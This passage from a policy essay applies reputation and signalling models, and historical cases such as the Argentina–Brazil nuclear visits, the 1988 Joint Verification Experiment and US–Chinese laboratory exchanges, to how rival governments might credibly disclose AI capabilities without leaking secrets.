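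## Can a reputation for honest claims replace enforcement?

Players in the sharing experiments could withhold a discovery but couldn't falsely claim one. Rival governments can make false claims, and no court will punish them for it. The usual hope is that a government will tell the truth so that its rival will believe it next time.

Suppose being believed is worth v to a state in each round of dealings, and the state values a payoff in the next round at a fraction δ of the same payoff now. A lie would gain it G today. If its rival discovers the lie before the next round and never believes it again, the state loses vδ in that round, vδ² in the one after, and so on. These losses add up to vδ/(1 − δ), so the state should stay truthful if:

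vδ/(1 − δ) ≥ G

With v = 1 and δ = 0.9, the left side is 9, and the state gains from any lie worth more than that. The limit is lower if exposure is uncertain or slow, or if the consequences don't last:

| What follows a lie | Largest gain at which honesty still pays |
|---|---|
| The rival finds out before the next round and never believes the state again | 9.0 |
| The rival finds out only half the time | 4.5 |
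| Each round brings a 10% chance that being believed stops mattering | 4.3 |
| The rival finds out at once but forgives the state after five rounds | 3.7 |
| The rival finds out only before the twelfth round | 2.8 |

A rival's threat never to believe a state again may be unrealistic. If the rival ignores everything the state says, it also misses any true information the state would have shared, so it has a reason to start listening again.

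### Deceivers who begin with the truth

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies how one party decides whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. People become credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, and this can sustain long-term arrangements without binding contracts. But an honest record doesn't prove that a state is honest, because a deceiver can build the same record and then exploit the trust it earns. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) describe this sequence as typical of such models, with the exploitation destroying the trust.

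Suppose a deceiver can gain 1 by lying about a small matter now, or tell the truth now and gain 10 by lying about a large matter next round. The later lie is worth 9 to it today, so it tells the truth about the small matter. An honest state would also tell the truth, so a rival that thought the state was 50% likely to be honest should still think so afterwards. Even if the large matter were ten rounds away, lying about it would be worth about 3.5 today, so the deceiver would tell the truth about small matters until then.

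A truth is better evidence if a deceiver would have lied. If lying would gain 10 in this round and 10 in the next, a deceiver prefers to lie now. It waits only if it expects the stakes to grow by more than 11% a round. (The worker in the earlier example needed only 5.6%, because he also earned something while he waited.)

With AI, the stakes could easily grow faster than that. A laboratory's accurate reports about today's systems would then be weak evidence that it will be honest when a claim could decide a crisis. An admission that hurts the laboratory's immediate interests is more persuasive, such as a report of a failed test just before a negotiation in which a success would have helped.

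### How a good name wears away

Even a party that values its good name may lose it gradually. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, study a player whose actions others can observe only through a noisy signal. Their main example works equally well for a laboratory that can report accurately or exaggerate, and a rival that can rely on its reports or ignore them. The first number in each cell is the laboratory's payoff and the second is the rival's:

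| | Rival relies on the report | Rival ignores the report |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory reports accurately | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Laboratory exaggerates | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The laboratory gets 1 more by exaggerating, whatever the rival does. In a single round, it would therefore exaggerate, the rival would ignore its report, and each would get 1. Both would do better if the laboratory reported accurately and the rival relied on its reports.

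If the rival thinks the laboratory might be a scrupulous one that never exaggerates, an ordinary laboratory can benefit by behaving like one. Earlier work had shown that if the ordinary laboratory is patient enough, its average payoff over the whole game is close to 2 or higher.

Cripps and colleagues prove that an ordinary laboratory cannot keep the reputation forever. If it never exaggerated, the rival could not tell it from a scrupulous one and would blame every failed check on chance. The laboratory could then exaggerate without losing credibility, so it would start to do so. An ordinary laboratory must therefore exaggerate some of the time, and the rival slowly learns from the checks what kind of laboratory it is.

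Suppose an outside check agrees with an accurate report 90% of the time and with an exaggerated one 60% of the time. The rival is 99% sure that the laboratory is scrupulous and never exaggerates, and thinks an ordinary laboratory would exaggerate one report in ten. After one failed check, the rival's confidence falls only to 98.7%, so an ordinary laboratory loses very little of the rival's trust by exaggerating occasionally. If it exaggerates one report in ten, the rival's confidence will typically take about 1,000 reports to fall to 50%. If ordinary laboratories exaggerate half their reports, and the rival knows this, the same fall will take about 50 reports.

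The theorem does not establish when a reputation will end, and two governments may never exchange as many as a thousand reports. For them, the early stage, when a trusted party loses little by exaggerating, probably matters more. Better checks are the obvious remedy. If every exaggeration were detected, the first would show that the laboratory was not scrupulous, and the threat of losing all later trust could keep it honest indefinitely.

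A discloser may not know what reputation it has, since a rival's intelligence service won't publish its assessments. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships*, extend their result to this situation.

### Honesty between governments

Fearon's model implies that a rival will ignore an announcement that requires no sacrifice to make. Sartori (2002), in *The Might of the Pen*, also assumes that talk requires no sacrifice, but her states deal with each other repeatedly, in situations that vary over time. A state caught bluffing finds it harder to communicate in the near future and is less likely to get what it wants. A state in a weak position may therefore do better to admit it, so that others believe the state when its position is strong.

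On this account, the value of a reputation for honesty depends on how often a state expects to have a real and impressive capability to announce. Suppose being believed is worth 2 to a state in rounds when it has one, and nothing otherwise. If it expects this in half of all rounds, v is 1 and its reputation deters lies worth up to 9, as before. If it expects this in one round out of ten, v is 0.2 and the state gains from any lie worth more than 1.8. A laboratory that expects to stay behind has the least reason to protect its reputation, and may also have the most to gain from a bluff.

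Guisinger and Smith (2002), in *Honest Threats*, also trace credibility to the future gains from an honest record. They compare records that belong to a country with records that belong to its leader. If the record is the leader's, citizens have a reason to remove a leader caught bluffing, presumably because a successor can start afresh. This risk gives the leader more reason to be honest, and Guisinger and Smith conclude that diplomacy works better when leaders are accountable at home. But a leader about to leave office has little to lose. With v = 1 and two rounds left, a leader who cared only about those rounds would gain from any lie worth more than about 1.7.

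Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* questions whether citizens behave this way, citing research that found they care more about whether a leader seems competent than about the nation's reputation. A leader who frightened off a rival with a false claim about AI might therefore gain support at home, even after the truth came out.

There is also less evidence about honesty than about resolve, a state's willingness to fight. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020) reviews several books and sees progress towards a consensus that reputation matters. But it criticizes the field for concentrating on resolve and paying too little attention to the psychology of the people who judge a reputation.

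Observers can draw the wrong lesson from a state's record. According to War on the Rocks' *What American Credibility Myth*, Saddam Hussein cited the American withdrawal from Lebanon after the 1983 attack on marines. Later American caution, including in Somalia and Kosovo, strengthened his belief that the United States would not accept heavy casualties to remove him. He had paid attention to his rival's record, but the 2003 invasion proved him wrong. An honest state could have a similar problem if its rival dismissed each true claim as a trick.

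### How AI developers' claims have held up

Outsiders can check some claims about AI much more directly than they can check a threat. For example, ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can figure out how unfamiliar, game-like environments work. The launch announcement for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave its score as 99.9%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which built the test, confirms this figure but also gives a score of 62.7%.

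The difference comes from the software around the model. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The other setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that ARC Prize published both the higher and lower scores on launch day.

OpenAI had already argued that the standard setup understates its models. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard got past the first level. With OpenAI's own setup, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels.

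Both sets of scores are real, but they are useful for different purposes. A rival government that wants to know what OpenAI's system can do in practice should probably look at the higher score, since OpenAI has no reason to switch off its own software. GPT-6 Astra's higher-scoring run was also cheaper, at $19,000 compared with $26,000. But a government that wants to compare models from different developers needs the standard score.

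DeepSeek V4 Pro was a similar case. It looked much closer to the American frontier on the benchmarks the company chose than on CAISI's tests. In both cases, the developer's choice of test or setup made its model look better, but neither case shows that a developer invented a result. A rival would have reason to trust the numbers and still ask how the developer chose them. If the two sides agreed on the tests and the setup beforehand, a gap between a claim and a check would be stronger evidence of dishonesty.

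These cases are limited evidence of what developers would say about a secret system. Outsiders could test all of these models, so a developer that invented a score would have expected someone to notice. By the logic of Sobel's model, these accurate claims are only weak evidence that a developer would be honest if a lie were unlikely to be discovered soon.

A company's exaggerations may also damage its government's credibility. Patell and Guest cite research on Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, AlphaGo. The research found that Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A rival that thinks this way could trust the US government less after an American company exaggerates what a new product can do.

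### When a state may soon stop needing to be believed

Patell and Guest describe two problems with a promise not to use a future AI advantage to threaten other countries' survival. The power shift problem is that a state with overwhelming power would face very different incentives. Its conduct today may be a poor guide to what it would do with that power, and penalties that seem heavy now might seem trivial then. The type shift problem is that the state's aims may change, because new people take charge or the same people come to want different things.

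In their formal example of a type shift, the rival can start a preventive war and lose c, or wait and risk losing V if the state turns aggressive and dominates it. The rival should wait only if the chance of that change is no more than c/V. If it would lose 20 from war and 100 from domination, it can tolerate up to a 20% chance that a restrained government becomes an aggressive one.

A claim about capability avoids much of this difficulty. The rival learns whether a promise of restraint was sincere only once the state has the power to break it, and by then the rival may be unable to punish the state. It can check a claim about an existing system while the state still has something to lose. A successful demonstration also remains valid after a change of government, although it becomes outdated as laboratories replace their systems. The rival would still need to judge a new leader's claims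 separately, especially if the previous leader had earned the reputation for honesty.

Changes of leadership may even help keep claims honest. In the noisy-checks example, exaggerating did little damage to the laboratory's reputation because the rival was already almost certain that the laboratory was scrupulous. A rival that knows the people in charge may have changed can't stay so certain, so each new report affects its beliefs more. Cripps and colleagues suggest that models of lasting reputations need a continuing source of uncertainty such as this.

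The power shift problem is harder to avoid, because a state protects its reputation only if it expects to need it. Patell and Guest think a state with a decisive advantage might outgrow the international system and care much less about how others treat it. As the first table shows, a 10% chance per round of no longer needing to be believed lowers the limit on lies from 9 to about 4.3. If the state were certain of this happening before the next round, the limit would be zero. It would probably be less certain, and Patell and Guest expect that even a dominant state would suffer some harm to its reputation.

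A state close to such an advantage may also want to understate its progress to avoid provoking an attack. This kind of lie is harder to expose. One good demonstration can prove that a system has a capability, but to verify a denial, the rival would have to establish that the systems it knows about lack the capability and that there are no others. Patell and Guest say that ruling out secret systems might mean tracking large amounts of computing power inside the country. A reputation for honesty would be most useful for denials, but a false denial is also the lie least likely to damage that reputation.

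### The receiver's promise not to copy

The same reasoning gives much less protection against copying. Suppose a breach of trust has a chance q of coming to light, and the other side finds out just before round d. The condition for keeping faith becomes:

qvδᵈ/(1 − δ) ≥ G

If a false claim has a 90% chance of exposure before the next round, the limit is 8.1. If silent copying has only a 20% chance of exposure, and that exposure would not come until just before the twelfth round, the limit is about 0.56. A state could therefore have good reason to avoid a lie worth 8 but still copy a method worth 1.

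Copying is hard to prove because a rival might have reached the same result alone. Suppose the discloser thinks there is a 50% chance that the receiver has copied its method. Suppose also that the receiver's chance of a visible advance within a year is 80% if it copied and 60% if it didn't. Seeing an advance should raise the discloser's suspicion only to 57%. If it stopped cooperating on evidence this weak, it would often punish an innocent partner. Such questions can stay unresolved for a long time, as in the dispute over whether Chinese laboratories keep up by training on American models' answers.

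The receiver can also hide what it has learned. In a model by Bils and colleagues, a known adversary may have a secret source of intelligence, and it delays using the information to seem ignorant. Its target then acts more openly. A receiver that had copied an AI method could likewise delay releasing a better system until it had seen the discloser's later demonstrations, so a lack of visible progress would be poor evidence that it had kept its promise.

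Discovering copying also does less to repair the harm than discovering a false claim. A receiver that discovers a false claim can go back to doubting the discloser, although it may not recover concessions it has already made. If the discloser discovers copying, it can end the exchange, but the receiver keeps the method and everything it has built with it.

Pressure at home is unlikely to help much. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit, and the same is probably true of copying a rival's technology.

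Power makes a state's threats believable, but it also makes it harder for others to believe that the state will hold back if they comply. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) cites a review of 15 prominent attempts by the United States to coerce other states, which found no complete successes. The paper finds that a reputation for restraint can help. A powerful receiver, with large laboratories and plenty of computing power, needs such a reputation more than a weak one does, because it could do more with whatever it copied.

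Patell and Guest suggest backing promises of restraint with a deposit. A state could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control, use them remotely, and lose them if it broke its word. A discloser could back its claims the same way, forfeiting the chips if an agreed test showed that a claim was false. The deposit would have to be large enough to outweigh the gain from lying, and a government might refuse to risk that much. Even a large deposit would do little to prevent copying, because the host country would rarely have proof that the receiver had broken a promise not to copy. A discloser that can't detect copying should therefore assume, when choosing what to show, that the receiver will copy all of it.

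## What step-by-step openness between rival states has achieved

Despite these risks, rival states have sometimes shown each other parts of their most secret weapons programmes, usually a little at a time. The idea of doing this deliberately owes much to the psychologist Charles Osgood, who proposed in 1962 that the United States start an arms race in reverse. It would take a small conciliatory step, invite the Soviet Union to respond, and take a larger step if the Soviets did. Osgood wanted these steps to show peaceful intentions rather than military capabilities, but they follow the same pattern as staged disclosure.

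*Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (Belfer Center, 2013) explains that each step had to be small and reversible enough to be safe, but large and clear enough to convince the other side that something had changed. Under Osgood's rules, quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), a state should take more risk as its rival responds, vary the kind of step, announce each one publicly before taking it, and ask for something in return. It should also continue for a considerable time even if the rival does nothing. In a gradual sale, by contrast, the seller stops as soon as the buyer misses a payment. Continuing without a response would be dangerous for a state whose steps leak secrets, because the rival could collect them and give nothing back.

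President Kennedy tried something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Five days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. A treaty banning atmospheric tests soon followed, and the two sides made matching cuts in military budgets and in the production of nuclear material for weapons. It is unclear how much of this Kennedy took from Osgood. The Belfer Center describes him as familiar with the book, but Clinton St. Quarterly reports that his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, did not hear of the scheme until many years later and thought Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the first announcement.

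The thaw had slowed by autumn, partly because the Soviet Union had started making its own proposals, and the United States had to match them or damage the goodwill between the two countries. Neither side had given up anything that would limit its options later, so even a hostile government might have been willing to take many of the same steps.

### When a step is too small to reassure

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd finds that two trustworthy states can reassure each other by taking risks for the sake of cooperation that an untrustworthy state would not take. A step that both kinds of state would take doesn't help a rival tell them apart.

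Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, present Kydd's model with simple payoffs. Two states each choose whether to cooperate, first on a minor issue and then on a major one. Both kinds of state lose equally if they cooperate and the other side doesn't, but only an untrustworthy state does better by exploiting its rival than by cooperating with it:

| | Both cooperate | Only the rival cooperates | Neither cooperates | Only this state cooperates |
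|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy state | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Untrustworthy state | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

On the minor issue, these payoffs are multiplied by α. Suppose each state thinks there is a 10% chance that the other is trustworthy. If only trustworthy states cooperate on the minor issue, an untrustworthy state that refuses gains 0.2α on average by exploiting a trustworthy rival. If it cooperates instead, it loses 0.8α on average on the minor issue but can then exploit a trustworthy rival on the major one, which is worth 0.2 on average. It therefore prefers to pretend to be trustworthy if α is below 0.2.

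A trustworthy state that cooperates can expect to lose 0.7α at first and gain 0.2 later. If it refuses, it can expect 0.1α and no later cooperation. It should therefore cooperate only if α is no more than 0.25. The first step has to be worth between 20% and 25% as much as the main issue. When the initial level of trust, t, is below one half, the general condition with these payoffs is:

2t ≤ α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t)

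Kydd concludes that trustworthy states can always find a suitable first step, however little they trust each other. The formula supports this, but the range of suitable steps can be very narrow. If t is 1%, α has to be between 0.0200 and 0.0204, and two governments that disagreed slightly about what a step was worth could easily miss that range.

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, almost all of them students, who played for small amounts of money. When the first-round stakes were a fifth of the second-round stakes, fewer than 60% of the players who cooperated in the first round were trustworthy. About half of all players were trustworthy, so this cooperation was only weak evidence of trustworthiness. When the first-round stakes were twice the second-round stakes, nearly 85% of first-round cooperators were trustworthy, but trustworthy players were much less willing to cooperate.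 Pairs of trustworthy players did best with intermediate stakes, as Kydd had predicted.

The players still did much worse than the model predicts. When they started with a one-in-three chance of meeting a trustworthy partner, 60% to 80% of trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even with intermediate stakes. At that level of trust the formula allows any α from 0.67 to 2, so the players had plenty of room for error. Rival governments may begin with less trust, but they have more time to think and can explain their actions.

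Kydd's condition matters most when the discloser is trying to learn about the receiver. If the receiver has seen nothing worth copying, its restraint is very weak evidence of what it would do with a real secret.

### Which capabilities can a state afford to show?

Some weapons work almost as well after a rival learns about them, while others may stop working. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives the example of American efforts to track Soviet missile submarines. The United States was very good at tracking them in the 1960s and kept this ability secret, because the Soviet Union could respond by making its submarines quieter. After a spy ring gave the secret away, the United States took years to regain some of the ability.

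In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) find that states are more likely to reveal a capability when it could be duplicated and when the rival may not be able to respond. They suggest that a government deciding whether to reveal a capability should ask whether it could replace the capability and how easily the rival could counter it. According to East German intelligence, the United States developed a way to interfere with Soviet military command systems in the early 1980s. It would have been hard to replace and fairly easy to counter, so there was a strong case for concealing it. In 1983, the United States revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence communications, to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. The intercepts were useful but not unique, and changing the communications system would have been slow and expensive for the Soviet Union.

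By these standards, a laboratory should be reluctant to reveal a software flaw that its government is relying on, since the rival can repair it. It would lose less by revealing one of many flaws that its AI system has found, if the system can easily find more. It should also consider whether the rival could learn to build a similar system, which may be a bigger danger than any countermeasure.

A government may also be able to show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. *Article Review 145* (Holmes 2020), a review of Green and Long's work, gives the hypothetical example of a navy that proves it can hit ships at a certain distance but conceals the missile's technical details. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union know that American stealth aircraft were effective and apparently fed the Soviets false information about the technology. In 1988 the CIA said it had no evidence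 of a Soviet system for countering stealth.

This approach is attractive for AI because sharing test results usually reveals less than sharing the training method. But false technical details may damage a state's reputation for honesty. A rival that discovered them might reasonably wonder whether the demonstration was also false.

### Inspections that reveal too much

A government that wants to prove it is not building something faces a harder problem. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring under any agreement to limit weapons must reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep to the agreement.

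Suppose a secret weapons effort costs a state 3 a year, has a 20% chance of succeeding each year and would be worth 40 if it worked. Keeping the agreement is worth 10, and the state values next year's payoffs at 90% of this year's. A year of cheating has an expected gain of 4.2 (90% of 20% of 40, minus the cost of 3). The state loses the agreement's benefits if the effort succeeds, because everyone then learns about the new weapons, or if it fails and the other side notices. Under Coe and Vaynman's formula, cheating is unattractive if the other side has at least a one-in-three chance of noticing a failed effort.

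Now suppose that satellites and spies provide a 15% chance, and inspecting each military base adds five percentage points. Inspectors would need to visit four bases. But suppose also that each visit improves their country's prospects in a war by 2, and that their country would rather attack than keep the agreement once its prospects have improved by more than 5. The inspected state can then safely open only two bases, so no agreement is possible. If the inspectors could use a method that improved their country's prospects by only 1 per base, opening all four would be safe.

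Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring revealed only whether the state was cheating, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting cheating was. This is a strong argument for measurement techniques that hide most of what they measure, including those for nuclear warheads.

Iraq is their clearest example of the problem. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but kept obstructing inspectors until shortly before the 2003 war. The office responsible for hiding weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Recordings of Saddam's meetings show his officials discussing the danger inspections posed to the government. American officials mostly took his resistance as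 a sign that he was hiding weapons.

Other scholars have argued that no inspections could have proved that Iraq had no secret programme. Coe and Vaynman reply that American investigators established this after the invasion, at modest cost. This shows that thorough enough inspections were possible, but the investigators could look almost anywhere because Saddam was no longer in power. Coe and Vaynman would say that this is the problem, since Saddam could not have safely allowed such access.

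A state may refuse inspections even if it is telling the truth. In the 1930s Britain resisted inspections of its armed forces partly because they would have shown how weak it was. The head of the navy worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", which might have made France doubt Britain's promise to defend it. The great powers did agree to limit large warships. These took years to build and were hard to hide from spies, so the powers didn't need to admit inspectors. They could not reach similar agreements on armies and aircraft.

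The United States and the Soviet Union only occasionally found ways to verify arms agreements without revealing too much to each other. Coe and Vaynman argue that talks to freeze nuclear forces failed in 1964, but similar talks later succeeded because satellites had improved. Mobile missiles were too easy to hide from satellites, so an agreement on intermediate-range missiles needed inspectors. The United States first proposed letting inspectors visit any missile-related site at any time, then realized it couldn't accept such visits itself. The 1987 INF Treaty allowed much more limited access. The United States had also found a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was a banned type, without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones.

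Coe and Vaynman's theory fits these cases well, but they chose the cases themselves, and other things changed at the same time. The Soviet government, for instance, had new leaders by 1987, who decided that their military was resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Still, the missile talks show that the design of a disclosure can matter more than its size. Monitoring one factory with a carefully chosen sensor revealed less than unrestricted visits would have, but still provided enough evidence.

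### Argentina and Brazil

In the late 1970s Argentina and Brazil were rivals with secret nuclear programmes, and each had reason to worry that the other might build a bomb. Neither had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Over about eight years they went from private warnings to formal inspections:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 1983 | Argentina announces that it can enrich uranium at a secret plant at Pilcaniyeu, after telling Brazil's president privately |
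| July 1987 | Brazil's president visits Pilcaniyeu |
| September 1987 | Brazil announces that it can also enrich uranium, after telling Argentina's president privately |
| April 1988 | Argentina's president attends the opening of a Brazilian enrichment plant at Iperó |
| November 1988 | Brazil's president visits an Argentine laboratory for reprocessing nuclear fuel |
| 1991 | The two countries create a joint inspection agency and agree to international inspections |

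Enrichment can produce fuel for power stations or material for bombs, so these sites were among the most sensitive in either country. Each government became more confident that the other would not surprise it with a nuclear development, and the visits made the later inspections easier to accept at home.

The visits were much weaker evidence that neither country was working on a bomb. A president can tour one plant without learning anything about another. In 1986 a Brazilian newspaper revealed a deep shaft at an air force site at Cachimbo, apparently meant for nuclear tests. Brazil's next president, Fernando Collor, symbolically closed it in 1990. By Kydd's reasoning, a government that wanted a bomb might still have shown visitors a plant it had already announced. It would have been much more reluctant to allow regular checks on all its nuclear material, so the 1991 agreements were more convincing.

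There is little sign that the visits leaked anything important. The two countries used different enrichment methods, and a short tour would have taught an Argentine engineer little about how to make a Brazilian centrifuge. Brazil was still protecting its secrets in 2004, when it refused to give international inspectors a full view of its centrifuges at Resende. Brazil and the inspectors eventually agreed on a way to account for the uranium while keeping parts of the machines hidden.

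Argentina and Brazil also had an easier claim to prove than a state revealing a powerful AI system would. They wanted to show that their programmes were not a threat, and neither needed to reveal how its technology worked. Relations had also improved before the visits. The two countries had settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná River in 1979, and Brazil had supported Argentina diplomatically during the 1982 Falklands War.

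### The nuclear tests of 1988

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Neither had ratified it when the Reagan administration said that some Soviet tests had probably exceeded the limit. The Soviet Union denied this and favoured estimating the size of explosions from the seismic waves they produced. American officials preferred to bury a cable near the bomb. The spreading blast crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens shows how powerful the explosion was.

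In the Joint Verification Experiment, each side let the other measure one of its tests. Scientists first visited each other's test sites in January 1988. A Soviet team then measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and an American team measured a Soviet explosion at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. They used the cable method and seismic measurements.

The experiment gave each side evidence that more statements could not have provided. As many seismologists had already argued, an explosion in the hard rock at Semipalatinsk produces stronger seismic signals than one of the same size in Nevada, so American estimates based on Nevada tests could overstate the size of Soviet explosions. Direct measurements of a Soviet explosion provided a much better basis for estimating the size of others. They also showed that both methods could work in practice. The two governments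 agreed on detailed monitoring rules in 1990, and the treaty came into force that December, sixteen years after they had signed it.

Some information was bound to leak because foreign scientists spent weeks at secret test sites. The more serious risk was that a cable so close to a bomb might pick up electrical signals that revealed something about the bomb's design. The 1990 rules let the host use equipment that blocked those signals. As with the missile sensor, the two sides reduced the leak by changing the measurement rather than measuring less often.

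This is probably the best of the three examples of staged disclosure, because the measurements addressed the exact point in dispute. The circumstances were also unusually favourable, because both countries had been testing nuclear weapons for decades, so neither could learn from the experiment that a bomb was possible, and they had already agreed on the limit they wanted to check.

### Laboratory exchanges with Russia and China

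Some of the scientists who met in 1988 helped start a wider exchange after the Soviet Union collapsed. In February 1992 the heads of the main American and Russian nuclear weapons laboratories visited each other's sites, some of which had been left off Soviet maps. Their scientists began with joint unclassified research, including experiments with extremely strong magnetic fields, and from 1994 they worked together to protect Russian nuclear material from theft.

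The Americans and Russians started with scientifically interesting subjects with little direct military value, so each side could judge the other's competence and reliability at low risk. The Americans also learned how poorly some Russian sites accounted for their nuclear material. Revealing this was risky for Russia, but both countries wanted to stop terrorists or other states from stealing the material. Like the chemical companies that share information about hazards, they competed less on this subject than on weapons.

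American and Chinese weapons scientists had been visiting each other since around 1979, and a formal exchange between their laboratories began in the mid-1990s. It focused on arms control and on protecting and tracking nuclear material. In 1998 the two sides demonstrated equipment for protecting and tracking this material at an institute near Beijing. American visitors also learned much about a Chinese programme that outsiders had rarely seen. China may have wanted them to, because its weapons would do little to deter countries that doubted its capabilities.

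The exchange ended in a dispute over espionage. In May 1999 a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox published a report accusing China of stealing design information on seven American nuclear warheads, including the W-88, one of the most advanced. The Cox Report warned that scientific visits and exchanges gave China opportunities to collect secrets.

This concern had some basis. In 1997 Peter Lee, a physicist who had worked at American weapons laboratories, pleaded guilty to giving Chinese scientists classified information during a visit to China in 1985. A friendly technical conversation can reveal more than either government intended. But the Cox Report itself dated the loss of the W-88 information to between 1984 and 1992, before the formal laboratory exchange began.

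In December 1999 four scholars, including the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, published an assessment through Stanford University arguing that the report contained factual errors and drew conclusions its evidence did not support. Panofsky questioned how much information about nuclear weapons China had obtained and how useful it would have been. Knowing some features of a warhead is far from enough to build it, and China had capable weapons scientists of its own. A member of the committee's staff replied with a list of errors in the scholars' essays.

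American intelligence agencies took a middle position. Their damage assessment, published in summary in April 1999, concluded that China had obtained classified information by spying and that this had probably helped it develop later weapons. But China had also learned from conferences, published research, contact with American and other scientists, and its own work. The agencies could not tell how much each source had contributed, and they had not seen China deploy any new nuclear weapon as a result.

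This makes it impossible to measure how much the exchanges leaked. The strongest public evidence of harm involves spying or informal contacts rather than the planned programme of the 1990s, but a piece of information from an approved visit could have helped Chinese scientists understand something they already had. For the same reason, the United States could not prove that the programme was safe. The programme stopped once politicians suspected a serious leak, although nobody had shown that the leak came from the programme.

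Governments that exchanged evidence about AI would probably face the same uncertainty. A government could reduce it by recording exactly what it showed and when, and later checking whether a rival's suspicious advance depended on any of it. The record would help rule out some accusations, but it wouldn't prove that the rival had made the advance alone.

### Small steps or warmer politics?

In several of these cases, relations were already changing when the two sides opened up. Small steps may have built trust, but governments may also have taken them because they had other reasons to get along.

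In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that they become more likely when political change inside a state makes its rival less sure what to expect. A new leader, a scandal or large protests might mean that a hostile government is ready to cooperate, or might change nothing, and that uncertainty can make an agreement worth trying. Her explanation doesn't depend on friendship or trust between the states.

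Suppose a state would gain 30 from an agreement if its rival complied and lose 30 if the rival cheated undetected. Monitoring would limit the loss from cheating to 10. If the state thinks the rival has only a 10% chance of complying, it expects to lose 6 even with monitoring, so it refuses. If a change of leadership raises that estimate to 40%, the state still thinks the rival will probably cheat, but it now expects to gain 6 with monitoring and lose 6 without it. Vaynman calls this path "risking" and predicts that it leads to agreements with strict monitoring.

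The INF Treaty fits this description. In September 1987 President Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders intended to cooperate. Soviet advisers had been trying to judge what Reagan's falling popularity and the Iran–Contra scandal meant for American policy. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably helped the two sides reach agreement. The nuclear test measurements of 1988 came less than a year later, so the same political opening probably made them possible too.

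But the political opening can't explain everything that followed. A friendlier Soviet leader could make American officials more willing to believe that Soviet tests had stayed within the limit, yet they still needed measurements to learn how strongly the rock at Semipalatinsk transmitted seismic waves. Those measurements would have been just as accurate if relations had later worsened.

In Argentina and Brazil, the effect of staging is harder to separate from that of political change. Argentina returned to civilian rule in 1983 and Brazil in 1985, before their presidents began visiting each other's nuclear plants. Both countries had new presidents by early 1990, and formal inspections followed the next year. Vaynman also describes a second path, "hedging", in which states that already cooperate informally write an agreement because they have become less sure of each other. The timing fits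 this well. But hedging should lead only to light monitoring, and Argentina and Brazil accepted regular inspections of all their nuclear material. The earlier visits may help explain why they accepted this, but both new presidents also wanted better relations with the United States and other suppliers of technology.

The laboratory exchanges suggest that trust built in small steps does not easily survive a change in politics. The exchange with China ended within months of the Cox Report, while similar work with Russia continued. Most of the work with Russia stopped after it annexed Crimea in 2014, even though scientists on the two sides had worked together for more than twenty years.

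## Proving a capability while revealing less

So far, the discloser has had to give something away at each step to be believed. Some methods reduce how much a disclosure leaks. If a method leaked almost nothing, the discloser could prove the whole claim at once instead of in small steps.

### Exchanging secrets one bit at a time

Cryptographers were working on a version of the hold-up problem in the early 1980s. Two people each hold a secret key, a long string of 0s and 1s that unlocks encrypted messages, and want to swap. Whoever sends a key first may get nothing back. In *How to Exchange (Secret) Keys*, Blum (1983) showed how they can swap without trusting each other, by taking turns sending one bit at a time.

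Suppose each key is 100 bits long, and Alice and Bob have each received 60 bits. Each has 40 left to guess, or about a trillion possibilities. If Alice takes one more bit and stops, she has half a trillion to try and Bob still has a trillion. She will probably finish first, but he needs only about twice as long. When only a few bits are left, either of them could guess the rest in a moment, so withholding the last one gains almost nothing. The exchange is therefore much less likely than a sale with a valuable last piece to collapse because each side expects the other to withhold at the end.

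To stop Alice from sending junk instead of real bits, each side holds many pairs of numbers, and anyone who knows both numbers in any one pair can work out that side's secret. Bob already knows one number from each of Alice's pairs, but Alice doesn't know which. Both sides then send all their numbers bit by bit. To protect her secret, Alice would have to falsify a number in every pair without choosing one that Bob knows. With 20 pairs, her chance of succeeding is about one in a million.

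Neither side has to trust a third party, but they need similar computing power. If Alice's computers were a thousand times faster, she could stop with a trillion possibilities left and check them all in a day, while Bob would need almost three years. Two AI powers could easily be this unequal.

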